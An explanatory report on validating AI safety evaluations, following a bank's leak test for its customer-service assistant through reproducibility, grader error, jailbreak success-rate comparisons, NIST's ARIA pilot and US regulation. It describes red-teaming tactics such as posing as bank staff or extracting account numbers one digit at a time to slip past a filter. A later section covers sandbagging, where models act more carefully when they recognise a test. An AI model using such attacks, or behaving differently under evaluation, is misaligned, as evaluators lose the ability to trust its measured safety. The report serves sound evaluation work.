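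This shows the value of sharing logs, but agreement after joint debugging is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that worked separately, because people tend to stop looking for faults once their numbers match. A bank that runs such a trial should collect every team's first results before the teams compare them, and keep those results.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the institutes had deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The standard deviation between institutes was 4.7 points, more than ten times the uncertainty that the UK and US teams reported for their own scores. Each score was correct for the instructions used, but a reader who saw only one would not know how much the instructions mattered.

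The second exercise, in February 2025, examined testing in different languages and compared automated graders with people (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The third was the test of AI agents by Seah and colleagues, published in January 2026. It is the largest so far but provides little evidence about reproducibility. For the tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the Singapore institute ran the main tests and sent the results to the others for labelling. Each combination of model and language had only one run, so the exercise can't separate an effect of language from run-to-run variation. Translation errors also made some of the tools fail. One model's pass rate in English is 57.1% in the chapter on Farsi but 60% in the chapter on French.

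The other part of the exercise tested two open models on cybersecurity challenges, with ten attempts at each task. The UK and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office each varied different settings, so their results show more about the effects of settings than about differences between laboratories. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success. Higher temperatures clearly reduced one model's success but not the other's (the report's closing summary swaps the two models). In a separate experiment on fraud and leaks, the Korean institute found that temperature had no significant effect on how safely an agent behaved. The bank therefore can't assume that a setting with no effect on one model will have none on another.

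On one of the two cybersecurity benchmarks, one model had mixed results over ten attempts on 49% of the tasks, and the other model did on 57%. Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts but changed little over the next five.

Some failures had nothing to do with the models' ability. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file or a lost connection, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Reproducibility trials can't detect a fault like this if every laboratory runs the same copy of the test, because they would all have the same fault and their results might still agree very well.

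### Measuring the reliability of agents

So far, reliability has meant the consistency of a score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the reliability of the system itself, which is closer to NIST's use of the word in the AI RMF. The paper borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics for them, each scored from 0 to 1.

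| Dimension | Metrics | Example for a bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same types of action, same order of actions, same cost | Five identical requests for a refund get the same answer |
| Robustness | Performance under faults, changes in data format, and rewording | A failed account lookup leads to a second attempt instead of an invented balance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | The assistant is less confident when it is wrong |
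| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Leaking a postcode counts for less than leaking a full card number |

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Suppose the bank's 120 flags come from 24 prompts that worked on all five tries. Consistency is then 1. If they come from 120 prompts that each worked once, those prompts score (2 × 0.2 − 1)² = 0.36 each, and the average over all 400 is 0.81.

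Five runs per task make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded at random half the time on every task would average 0.2 on outcome consistency instead of 0. Rabanser and colleagues have also corrected a mistake in the outcome consistency formula from an early preprint, so anyone who quotes these figures should note which version they come from.

One measure of robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy. This ratio can hide large changes in the rate of rare failures. If rewording the prompts doubles the leak rate of a bank's model from 6% to 12%, the share of safe responses falls from 94% to 88%. The ratio is about 0.94, which looks reassuring. The bank should compare the leak rates directly.

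The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 26 verified customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded each task in five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

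The dimensions did not improve together. Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but some did much worse when a task was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at recognising which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

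Current agents are far from perfect, so Rabanser and colleagues reject the argument that reliability will take care of itself as models improve, though they accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. If two agents are both 90% accurate, the one that always fails on the same tasks is easier to repair or restrict. Consistency isn't always good, however, because a fraudster could easily exploit an assistant that leaks information every time somebody sends a particular message.

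The study excludes deliberate attacks, covers two benchmarks with one agent design for each, and uses a language model to judge safety. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The bank can use the metrics to describe how its assistant treats ordinary customers, but it still needs the leak test.

Princeton University's comment to NIST, sent in March 2026, draws on an earlier version of the study with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The NIST AI 800-2 draft treats the number of tries per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they want reports to show how much results vary on each task and how changes in wording and environment affect them. They also want claims to include whether a person checks the system's output before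 it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to an employee who reviews its drafts but unacceptable when it answers customers directly, as the bank's assistant does.

### What another team needs

How much the bank has to share depends on what the other team wants to repeat.

- To recalculate the score, a team needs the 2,000 labels, with a number identifying the prompt behind each one.
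- To grade the responses again, it needs the responses, the grader's instructions and version, and the test database.
- To run the test again, it needs the prompts, the exact code and settings, and access to the same version of the assistant.
- To build an equivalent test, it needs the written claim, the definition of a leak, and the attack families with their weights.

An outsider can recalculate the score or grade the responses again from the bank's records alone. Rerunning the test also requires the assistant, so nobody can do it once the supplier retires the model. The saved responses are then the only lasting evidence of how version 2.3 behaved. Epoch AI publishes the prompt, response and score for each question in its benchmarking hub, and its internal system links every result to the exact revision of the code.

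The bank can't be that open, because publishing its 400 prompts would give fraudsters a list of attacks, some of which work, and developers might train future models on them. The same conflict occurs in tests for dangerous knowledge. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute's answer is to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding details such as successful jailbreaks and datasets on weapons and cyberattacks.

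Keeping prompts secret hinders rerunning a test more than building an equivalent one. Another team can write its own prompts from the published claim without seeing the bank's, and this is a harder check than rerunning the bank's prompts. But if the two scores disagree, somebody has to examine both sets of prompts to find out why.

Escrow is a reasonable compromise. The bank deposits the prompts, code and responses with an independent party, such as an audit firm, and publishes everything else. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the deposited files. This short code changes if anyone alters a single character, so nobody can later replace the difficult prompts without detection. The independent party can rerun the test for a regulator or supervise a researcher who needs to see particular items. The bank can release the prompts once it has retired them and fixed the weaknesses.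 It can also release the responses without exposing anyone if the test database contains only invented customers.

### When to validate again

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that changes a validated method must assess the change's influence and validate the method again if the change affects the original validation. The bank can treat changes to its test and its assistant the same way. A change rarely affects all of the evidence, so the bank needs to replace only the parts that depended on what changed.

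| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | The score and the grader's error rates | The full run, with new human labels |
| Engineers edit the assistant's instructions or filters | The score, and possibly the grader's error rates | The full run, with a small sample of labels to check the grader |
| The assistant gains an ability, such as reading attachments | Coverage of the possible attacks | New prompts, then the full run |
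| The grader's model or instructions change | The grader's error rates | Grading of saved responses that people have labelled |
| Somebody adds, removes or rewrites prompts | Comparisons with earlier scores | Both sets of prompts on the same version of the assistant |
| Developers change how the tool extracts labels or handles errors | Verification of the tool | The stubs, then a recalculation from the logs |
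| The bank offers the assistant in Polish | Most of the evidence | A new claim and a new validation |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a published example of a change to the test itself. Its developers used the method from Anthropic's study to adjust the time, processing power and memory for each task. They also repaired faulty tasks and removed ones that had become too easy. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, but removing easy tasks also lowers the average score, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

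Replacing the grader takes less work if the bank has kept the 2,000 responses, because people have already labelled 590 of them. If the new grader flags 115 responses and 100 of those are already labelled, staff need to read only the other 15 to know how many of its flags are correct. This comparison shows how the two graders differ on version 2.3, but it doesn't establish the new grader's error rates on version 2.4.

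The bank gets no notice of a silent update, so staff should also rerun the same 400 prompts on a schedule. They can treat a difference between runs that exceeds the repeatability limit as a warning. The trial put this limit at 0.8 points, but from only three pairs of runs, and the standard error of 0.38 points implies a limit of about 1.1. If the test gives 6.0% in March and 7.4% in April with no recorded change, something has probably changed. Chance alone would produce a difference above the limit about once in 20 comparisons, so staff should repeat the run before they question the supplier.

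UK AISI reports that, when time is short, the French institute recommends first working out which results would change the decision, and starting with light testing to see whether more is needed. For a minor edit to the assistant's instructions, the bank might begin with the attack prompts that worked before and the control requests from logged-in customers. A good result on those attack prompts can't replace the full score, because the engineers may have written the edit to stop those particular attacks.

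## Linking test scores to risk in real use

Suppose three teams repeat the bank's test, have people correct the labels, and all get a leak rate of 3.9% per attempt. The bank's managers would still not know how many leaks to expect after launch or how much harm they would do. The AI RMF treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and NIST AI 700-2, a report on a pilot evaluation, repeats this definition (NIST, 2025). A leak rate under attack is not enough to determine either the probability or the consequences, because it leaves out how often people attack and how much harm each leak does.

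The missing probability comes from the assistant's exposure:

expected leaks = conversations × share that are attacks × leak rate per attack

If the assistant handles 500,000 conversations a month, and each attack is one conversation, the results are as follows.

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Attacks a month | Expected leaks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | About 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | About 20 |
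| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 195 |

The bank's interval for the leak rate ran from 2.2% to 5.6%, so the upper end is about two and a half times the lower. The share of attacks in the table varies a hundredfold. Unless the bank can narrow the range for the share of attacks, measuring the leak rate more precisely will barely improve the forecast.

Staff could estimate the share of conversations that contain attacks from the logs of an older chatbot. If they read 1,000 random conversations and find no attacks, the share is no more than about 0.3% by the rule of three. That could still mean up to 1,500 attacks and 59 leaks a month, so they would need to read more conversations.

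The calculation also assumes that real attacks succeed as often as the test prompts. But if the 3.9% comes from about 16 prompts that work every time, a fraudster who discovers one can keep using it, and 50 attacks could produce nearly 50 leaks. The assistant may also leak by accident. If it mixed up two customers in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, it would cause about 50 leaks a month, which 400 adversarial prompts would not measure.

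The severity of leaks can matter as much as their number. If the bank estimates that a leaked postcode costs £50 and a leaked full account record costs £5,000, then 195 leaked postcodes cost slightly less than two leaked records. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail. Such scoring treats observed frequencies as calibrated probabilities and ignores severity. The bank can account for severity with little extra work by having its reviewers grade every leak they confirm.

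### Agreement with other measures

A score is less likely to be an artifact of one tool if a quite different way of measuring the same risk gives a similar result. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) checked for such agreement in a crossed evaluation of five benchmarks based on written policies. It concludes that the scores depend on the test protocol and are not intrinsic properties of a model. Construct validity held for concrete categories of harm but failed substantially for categories that depend on norms or context.

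That is fairly encouraging for the bank's narrow claim, because whether a response contains another customer's true address is a concrete question. A broader claim that the assistant respects customers' privacy would be more doubtful. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* also suggests that the choice of benchmark matters less than whether evaluators report and calibrate the procedure's details and match them to the claim.

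The bank could hire skilled testers to attack the assistant for a week. They should find the same weak points as the tool, though their success rate may differ because they can adapt to each response. The tool had the least success with direct requests and the most when the sender posed as bank staff. If the testers' results rank the three attack families in the same order, that mildly supports the tool. Three families have only six possible orders, so the two methods would agree by chance one time in six. With six families, they would agree by chance one time in 720.

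The testers should not have seen the 400 prompts, and people should judge their results. Otherwise both methods could miss the same attacks or share the same grading errors, and their agreement would mean little.

### Scores that follow general capability

A safety score can improve just because models are becoming more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) is named after the practice of presenting such gains as progress in safety. It combined models' results on capability benchmarks into a single score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability and with the computation used in training.

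Truthfulness and resistance to fixed adversarial inputs were highly correlated with capability. Bias, calibration and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had relatively low correlations with it. The correlation was negative for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the risk of helping with weapons, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse.

The measurements are from 2024, and the correlations may have changed since. In later work on agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability, a different property, had improved much less than accuracy, which suggests a weaker link.

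A correlation with capability isn't always a fault in the test. A more capable assistant may be better at noticing that somebody's story about a joint account makes no sense, which benefits customers. But the test then gives a buyer little information that a capability benchmark wouldn't. If the correlation across assistants were 0.9, capability would account for 81% of the variance in the leak rates. A vendor with results for many models could check whether the leak rate still predicts human attackers' success among models of similar capability. The bank can't do this itself because it has only one assistant, but it can ask the vendor to do it.

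### Predicting what happens after launch

The most persuasive evidence that test scores reflect risk in real use would be a record of scores that correctly predicted incidents, but very little such evidence exists. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports that benchmarks are rarely validated against the deployment outcomes that people assume they represent. The paper describes a failure called proxy displacement, in which people treat a convenient metric as a measure of something complex without evidence that it measures it. For example, they treat pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a program passes its tests, as a measure of code quality.

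The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It cites error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which implies that some harms appear only after deployment.

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks from universities and companies. They found a gap between the benchmarks' intended uses and their practical usefulness for evaluating deployed systems. The developers also said that it is hard to get raters to agree about safety and that they were unsure how to address threats to external validity. Five interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but the developers' account is more credible because they have reason to think well of benchmarks. Li and colleagues conclude that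 developers should integrate safety benchmarks with the settings where people use the systems.

The bank could do this with a limited release, opening the assistant to a tenth of its customers in the first month. If those customers have 50,000 conversations and 1 in 100 is an attack, the test predicts about 20 leaks from 500 attacks, though the number would usually fall between 11 and 29 by chance. Forty leaks would be strong evidence that the test underestimates the real rate.

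If only 1 in 10,000 is an attack, the bank would see about five attacks. At a leak rate of 3.9%, there is an 82% chance that none succeeds. Even if the real rate were five times as high, the chance would be 34%. A month with no successful attacks would therefore be weak evidence that the test's leak rate is accurate.

The bank also has to find the leaks itself, because a fraudster who obtains an address will not report it and the customer it belongs to may never know. Staff can read a random sample of conversations and everything the grader flags, as they did in the test. They can also add fictitious customers to the live database. Nobody has an innocent reason to use those customers' details, so any use of them is evidence of a leak.

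### Whether mitigations change the score

A leak test should give a lower score after the bank does something that prevents leaks, but the harm from leaks may not fall by the same proportion. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* similarly points out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve actual harm.

Suppose engineers add a filter that removes any string of eight digits. The flagged rate falls from 6% to 2%, but people who read the responses find that the leak rate has fallen only from 3.9% to 3.5%. The filter mainly removed the made-up and masked numbers that had been causing false alarms. Someone who looked only at the flagged rate would conclude that the engineers had eliminated two-thirds of the leaks.

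A better experiment makes a change whose effect is known. The blank run, with an empty customer database, should give a corrected rate close to zero. With the records restored and all the filters off, the rate should be higher than in the launch configuration. If all three configurations score about the same, the test is measuring something else.

Then the hired testers, who know about the new filter, attack the assistant with and without it. If they can get past the filter by asking for account numbers one digit at a time, the filter lowers the score on the 400 fixed prompts much more than it lowers the risk.

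### When attack success rates are comparable

Vendors and researchers often quote attack success rates side by side. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing them. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical example. It would not make sense to compare the two-year survival rate under a new treatment with the three-year rate under an old one, however large the trials.

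Published work on jailbreaks contains comparisons much like that. In one, a method called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, and a rival called GCG had 31%. GCG produced one response to each harmful request. Generation Exploitation produced 392, using 49 combinations of settings eight times each, and a scoring model picked the response most likely to count as a success. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response among 392 is

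1 − 0.99^392 = 98%

The large gap therefore doesn't show that Generation Exploitation is the better method. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 chances per request, which its 500 optimisation steps would allow.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The graders differed, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeated sampling alone seems to account for much of the success credited to jailbreak methods.

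Attack goals can differ too. The same 160 requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it is unlikely to violate any sensible policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged one of the ten requests in the political activities category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Yet the earlier study had cited a success rate above 80% in this category as a sign that models were failing to follow the policy.

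Finally, the grader may make different errors on different systems. Suppose two systems each fail in half of all attacks, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. On system A, it catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the safe responses, so the measured failure rate is 46%. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader. In practice, two graders often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Attacks that add strings of gibberish can also make a model ramble, and some graders misclassify the rambling as compliance.

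Suppose a vendor tells the bank that 12% of its own attack prompts succeed against a rival assistant. This isn't necessarily worse than 3.9%. If the vendor tried each prompt ten times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked, and every prompt had the same chance of working on each attempt, the rate per attempt would be only about 1.3%. The bank can't tell which assistant is safer until it knows the number of tries, the vendor's definition of a leak and the grader's error rates on both assistants. With the result of every attempt, it could calculate both rates in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such detailed records are often missing, so they had to run their own experiments.

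None of this applies to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure. If a tester extracts one real account number, the bank has learnt that the weakness exists, and no success rate is necessary.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to connect automated tests with human use through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing checks claimed capabilities, red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing examines how people use it in ordinary conditions. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, says that tracing an application through all three could eventually show which risks occur, how often, and which mitigations work as intended.

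Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to the full report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (NIST AI 700-2), by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025). The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. NIST used spoilers as a harmless substitute for privileged content such as private personal information, so this scenario is the closest to the bank's. Meal Planner had to respect dietary restrictions, and Pathfinder had to plan travel without inventing facts.

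In the pilot reported in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), model testing was very small, with three scripted prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. Fifty-one red teamers and 19 field testers also answered questionnaires. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues across the pilot, and no language model did any grading.

NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk, and combined them in a "measurement tree". Individual answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below. The overall score is the highest of the three testing levels. NIST published these examples:

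| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the three applications, because each did a different task. Within each row, model testing gave the lowest score for A and B but the highest for C, the meal planner. Anyone who ran only the scripted prompts would therefore have been too optimistic about A and B and perhaps too pessimistic about C. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users of the meal planner may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. They also note that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples.

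The TV Spoilers results suggest that the bank should be cautious about relying on complaints, because people may well not recognise when they have received information they shouldn't have. Field testers were asked whether the application had revealed spoilers, and their answers gave a risk score of 0. Annotators who read the field test dialogues gave a score of 3.26 for guardrail violations. The comparison is imperfect, because annotators also counted cases where the application withheld permitted information, and the 0 may be a median that hides a few testers who did notice spoilers.

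The pilot has serious limits as a measurement. The scores have no uncertainty estimates. NIST matched the questions to the construct only after testing had finished, and Greenberg and colleagues list formal validation of the scoring instrument as future work. In 111 of 964 risk assessments, annotators said they could not determine whether a guardrail violation had occurred. Because the overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, eight scripted prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs decided the meal planner's result. The field testers were following instructions in a study, which is more realistic than a script but differs from ordinary use.

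The pilot is therefore better support for testing at several levels than for any particular score. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, makes the same case in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, where he calls a single number "often insufficient" for systems this complex. ARIA doesn't certify products, and NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* states that NIST does not set thresholds or choose metrics for outside evaluators. The bank can copy the design by using its 400 prompts as the model test, its hired testers as red teamers and its limited release as a field test, but it will have to set its own threshold for each.

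### What the assistant adds to existing risks

A fraudster who can't trick the assistant may call the bank and trick a person instead. The assistant adds to the risk only if it makes fraud easier. A leak rate can't establish that because the test doesn't compare the assistant with anything else.

Uplift studies measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task, usually by giving access to a random half of the participants. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the initial public draft of its guidance on these studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. The draft is still open for comment, so it is too early for an auditor to treat it as settled practice.

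The bank could recruit 120 people and ask them to obtain a fictitious customer's address. Half could use the assistant and the telephone line, and the other half only the telephone line. If 9 of the 60 people with the assistant succeeded and 6 of the 60 without it did, the difference would be 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ± 12 points, which is too wide to show whether the assistant helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, the bank would need about 680 people in each group.

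That is a lot of people for one customer service assistant, and the bank would probably settle for a comparison with its records of telephone fraud. The method makes more sense where a single successful attack could do enormous harm, or where many organisations can share the cost. It has one advantage over any set of prompts, which is that participants have to find attacks that work, so the result reflects how hard this is for ordinary people.

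### Models that behave differently under test

All the bank's estimates assume that the assistant responds to a test prompt as it would to the same message from a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other contexts, a pattern known as sandbagging. In a test of dangerous abilities, this makes a model look less capable than it is. A leak test can underestimate the rate of leaks in real use if the assistant is more careful when a conversation looks like a test.

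The size of the effect depends on how often that happens:

measured rate = *d* × (rate when the model detects a test) + (1 − *d*) × (rate when it doesn't)

where *d* is the share of test prompts that the model recognises as a test. If *d* is one half and the assistant never leaks on those prompts, a measured rate of 3.9% corresponds to 7.8% in real use. The experiments show that models can behave differently under test, but they don't supply a value of *d* for the bank's assistant.

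The bank can look for the effect by running the same attacks in two settings. In one, the database contains names such as "Test User 17" and every conversation starts with an attack. In the other, the names are realistic and the attack follows a few questions about opening hours. If the leak rate is 2% in the obvious test and 6% in the realistic one, the bank should distrust the lower figure. The added questions might make the attack more effective, so staff should also test each change separately.

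Equal rates would be less informative, because the model might recognise both settings as tests, or neither. A stronger check is to send some of the attacks to the live assistant through the public website, targeting the fictitious customers in the live database. The wording of the attack is then almost the only clue that it is a test. If the live rate is higher than the test rate, staff should rule out a difference in filters or model version before attributing the gap to the model recognising the test.

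### The civil society objection

On 31 March 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks could leave out the people whom AI systems harm. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) is based partly on NFHA's own test of whether language models steer homebuyers towards different homes according to race. NFHA found that the highest-stakes decisions were the initial ones about what to measure and why. It argues that without explicit guidance on civil rights for those decisions, even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms.

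The housing test used automated scoring, but NFHA reports that people still had to audit the raw data. They found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed. In its letter, NFHA therefore asks NIST to recommend human review, red-teaming and field testing alongside automated benchmarks in high-stakes fields such as housing and lending. It also asks for separate results for protected groups, monitoring after deployment, and a role for legal and compliance staff in designing evaluations.

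Defenders of automated benchmarks can reply that they can be used alongside other tests. They are cheap and fast enough to reject unsuitable systems before people spend weeks on closer testing. NIST presents the draft as covering one type of evaluation. NFHA doesn't oppose automated benchmarks, and asks NIST to help create more of them for housing, lending and other fields.

The reply is sound if organisations actually use the tests for screening. They can reject an assistant without further study if it leaks on a third of simple attacks, but one that passes still needs closer examination, whereas people who pass a medical screening usually need no further tests. If the bank launches as soon as the automated score is below 5%, it isn't using the test for screening, and NFHA's objection applies in full.

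Screening also can't detect a harm that its designers left out. Suppose the assistant sometimes confuses customers who share a surname. This mistake would most affect communities where a few surnames are very common. If 40 of the bank's 400 prompts concern such customers, and the assistant leaks on 12% of those and 3% of the other 360, the overall rate is still 3.9%. The bank would have to report the groups separately to notice the difference.

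Even then, 40 prompts would give an interval of about ± 8 percentage points around the 12%, using the earlier correlation between repeated tries. Narrowing this to ± 3 points would take about 270 prompts for that group alone. The bank would have to plan these prompts before the test. It would be more likely to think of this if someone from those communities, or a complaints handler who deals with such mix-ups, had helped define the claim.

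## The evidence auditors would expect

MEASURE 1 is voluntary, so nobody can fine the bank simply for validating its leak test badly. But regulators, business partners and the bank's own board may want evidence before they rely on a figure like 3.9%. The evidence the bank must show depends on who asks and what they have the power to demand.

### State laws on testing and audits

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a statute in force since 1 January 2026, gives companies some legal protection for following NIST guidance. It prohibits a few practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite self-harm. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through outside feedback, testing (including red-teaming), following state agency guidelines, or an internal review. The internal review counts if the company "substantially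 complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognised framework. A company that finds the violation in one of the other ways, such as red-teaming, doesn't need to follow NIST.

The statute doesn't define substantial compliance, and the profile has no pass mark that a court could use. The defence would also be of little use to the bank, because none of the prohibitions covers an accidental leak of customer data. The attorney general's investigative powers are a better guide to what a company should keep on file. If a consumer complaint alleges a violation, the attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and the system's known limitations. A company that has kept a proper record of unmeasured risks will already have most of the information it needs about those limitations.

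In Colorado, by contrast, Governor Jared Polis signed a law on 14 May 2026 that replaces the state's 2024 AI act, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only automated tools used for "consequential decisions". Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and the affirmative defences among the provisions the legislature removed. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, notes that alignment with the AI RMF is therefore no longer a legal defence there. No company ever used that defence, because the 2024 act never took effect.

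The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

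The bank is not a frontier developer, though the supplier of its model may be. The Illinois auditor's report must describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any material deviations from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The bank could learn something about its supplier from this copy, but the audit assesses compliance with the developer's duties on catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. A supplier's passing the audit would therefore not show whether the bank's assistant leaks addresses.

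The act also does not require the auditor to judge whether a test score is valid. The developer has to publish a framework that describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and then comply with it. If the framework promises a test but no check of the grader, the developer can comply while using a poor grader. The act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that reported scores it knew were wrong could violate that prohibition.

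### What bank supervisors can ask

If the bank also operates in the United States, SR 11-7 is also relevant. It is the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing the risk of errors in banks' models, and NIST's Playbook refers readers of MEASURE 1.3 to it. Bankers know it for three parts of validation: checking that a model is conceptually sound, monitoring it, and comparing its outputs with outcomes. They also know it for "effective challenge", which means criticism from informed people with enough influence to get changes made.

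The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, superseded SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance jointly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance's scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and that banks will face no supervisory criticism for not complying with the guidance.

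The new guidance's definition of a model also excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it. On a plain reading, the guidance covers neither version of the bank's grader, because a search for account numbers is a fixed rule and a language model judge is generative AI. An auditor can still use SR 11-7's questions about conceptual soundness and outcomes, but should not cite it as a current requirement.

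Banks still need controls for tools that the guidance excludes. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote from the guidance under which a bank's own risk management should determine those controls. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, written for internal auditors, points out that a tool marked "out of scope" still influences decisions and handles somebody's data.

Bank examiners have started to ask about AI. Reuters reported in June that regulators were raising it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The OCC announced its own framework for examiners on 4 November in *Super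 Intelligence* (2026), which uses the new federal term for AI.

The OCC's framework (OCC, 2026) comes closest to guidance written for the bank's case, because it covers generative AI and names customer service among its uses. It has 16 components in six groups. In one group, assurance, the OCC asks for evidence that controls keep working. This group consists of testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit. The OCC wants scrutiny to increase with the consequences of failure, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that helps staff with drafts.

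Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. It also summarises a suggestion that monitoring cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The bank's leak rate is an average, so an examiner who follows that suggestion would also ask about the worst single leak.

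### Four kinds of outside confidence

People use "audited", "certified" and "accredited" loosely, and a bank can pay for one when it needs another.

| Kind of check | Who does it | What they examine | What it could show about the leak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | A department of the bank that reports to the board | Anything the board wants examined | Whether staff followed the plan and reported the result honestly |
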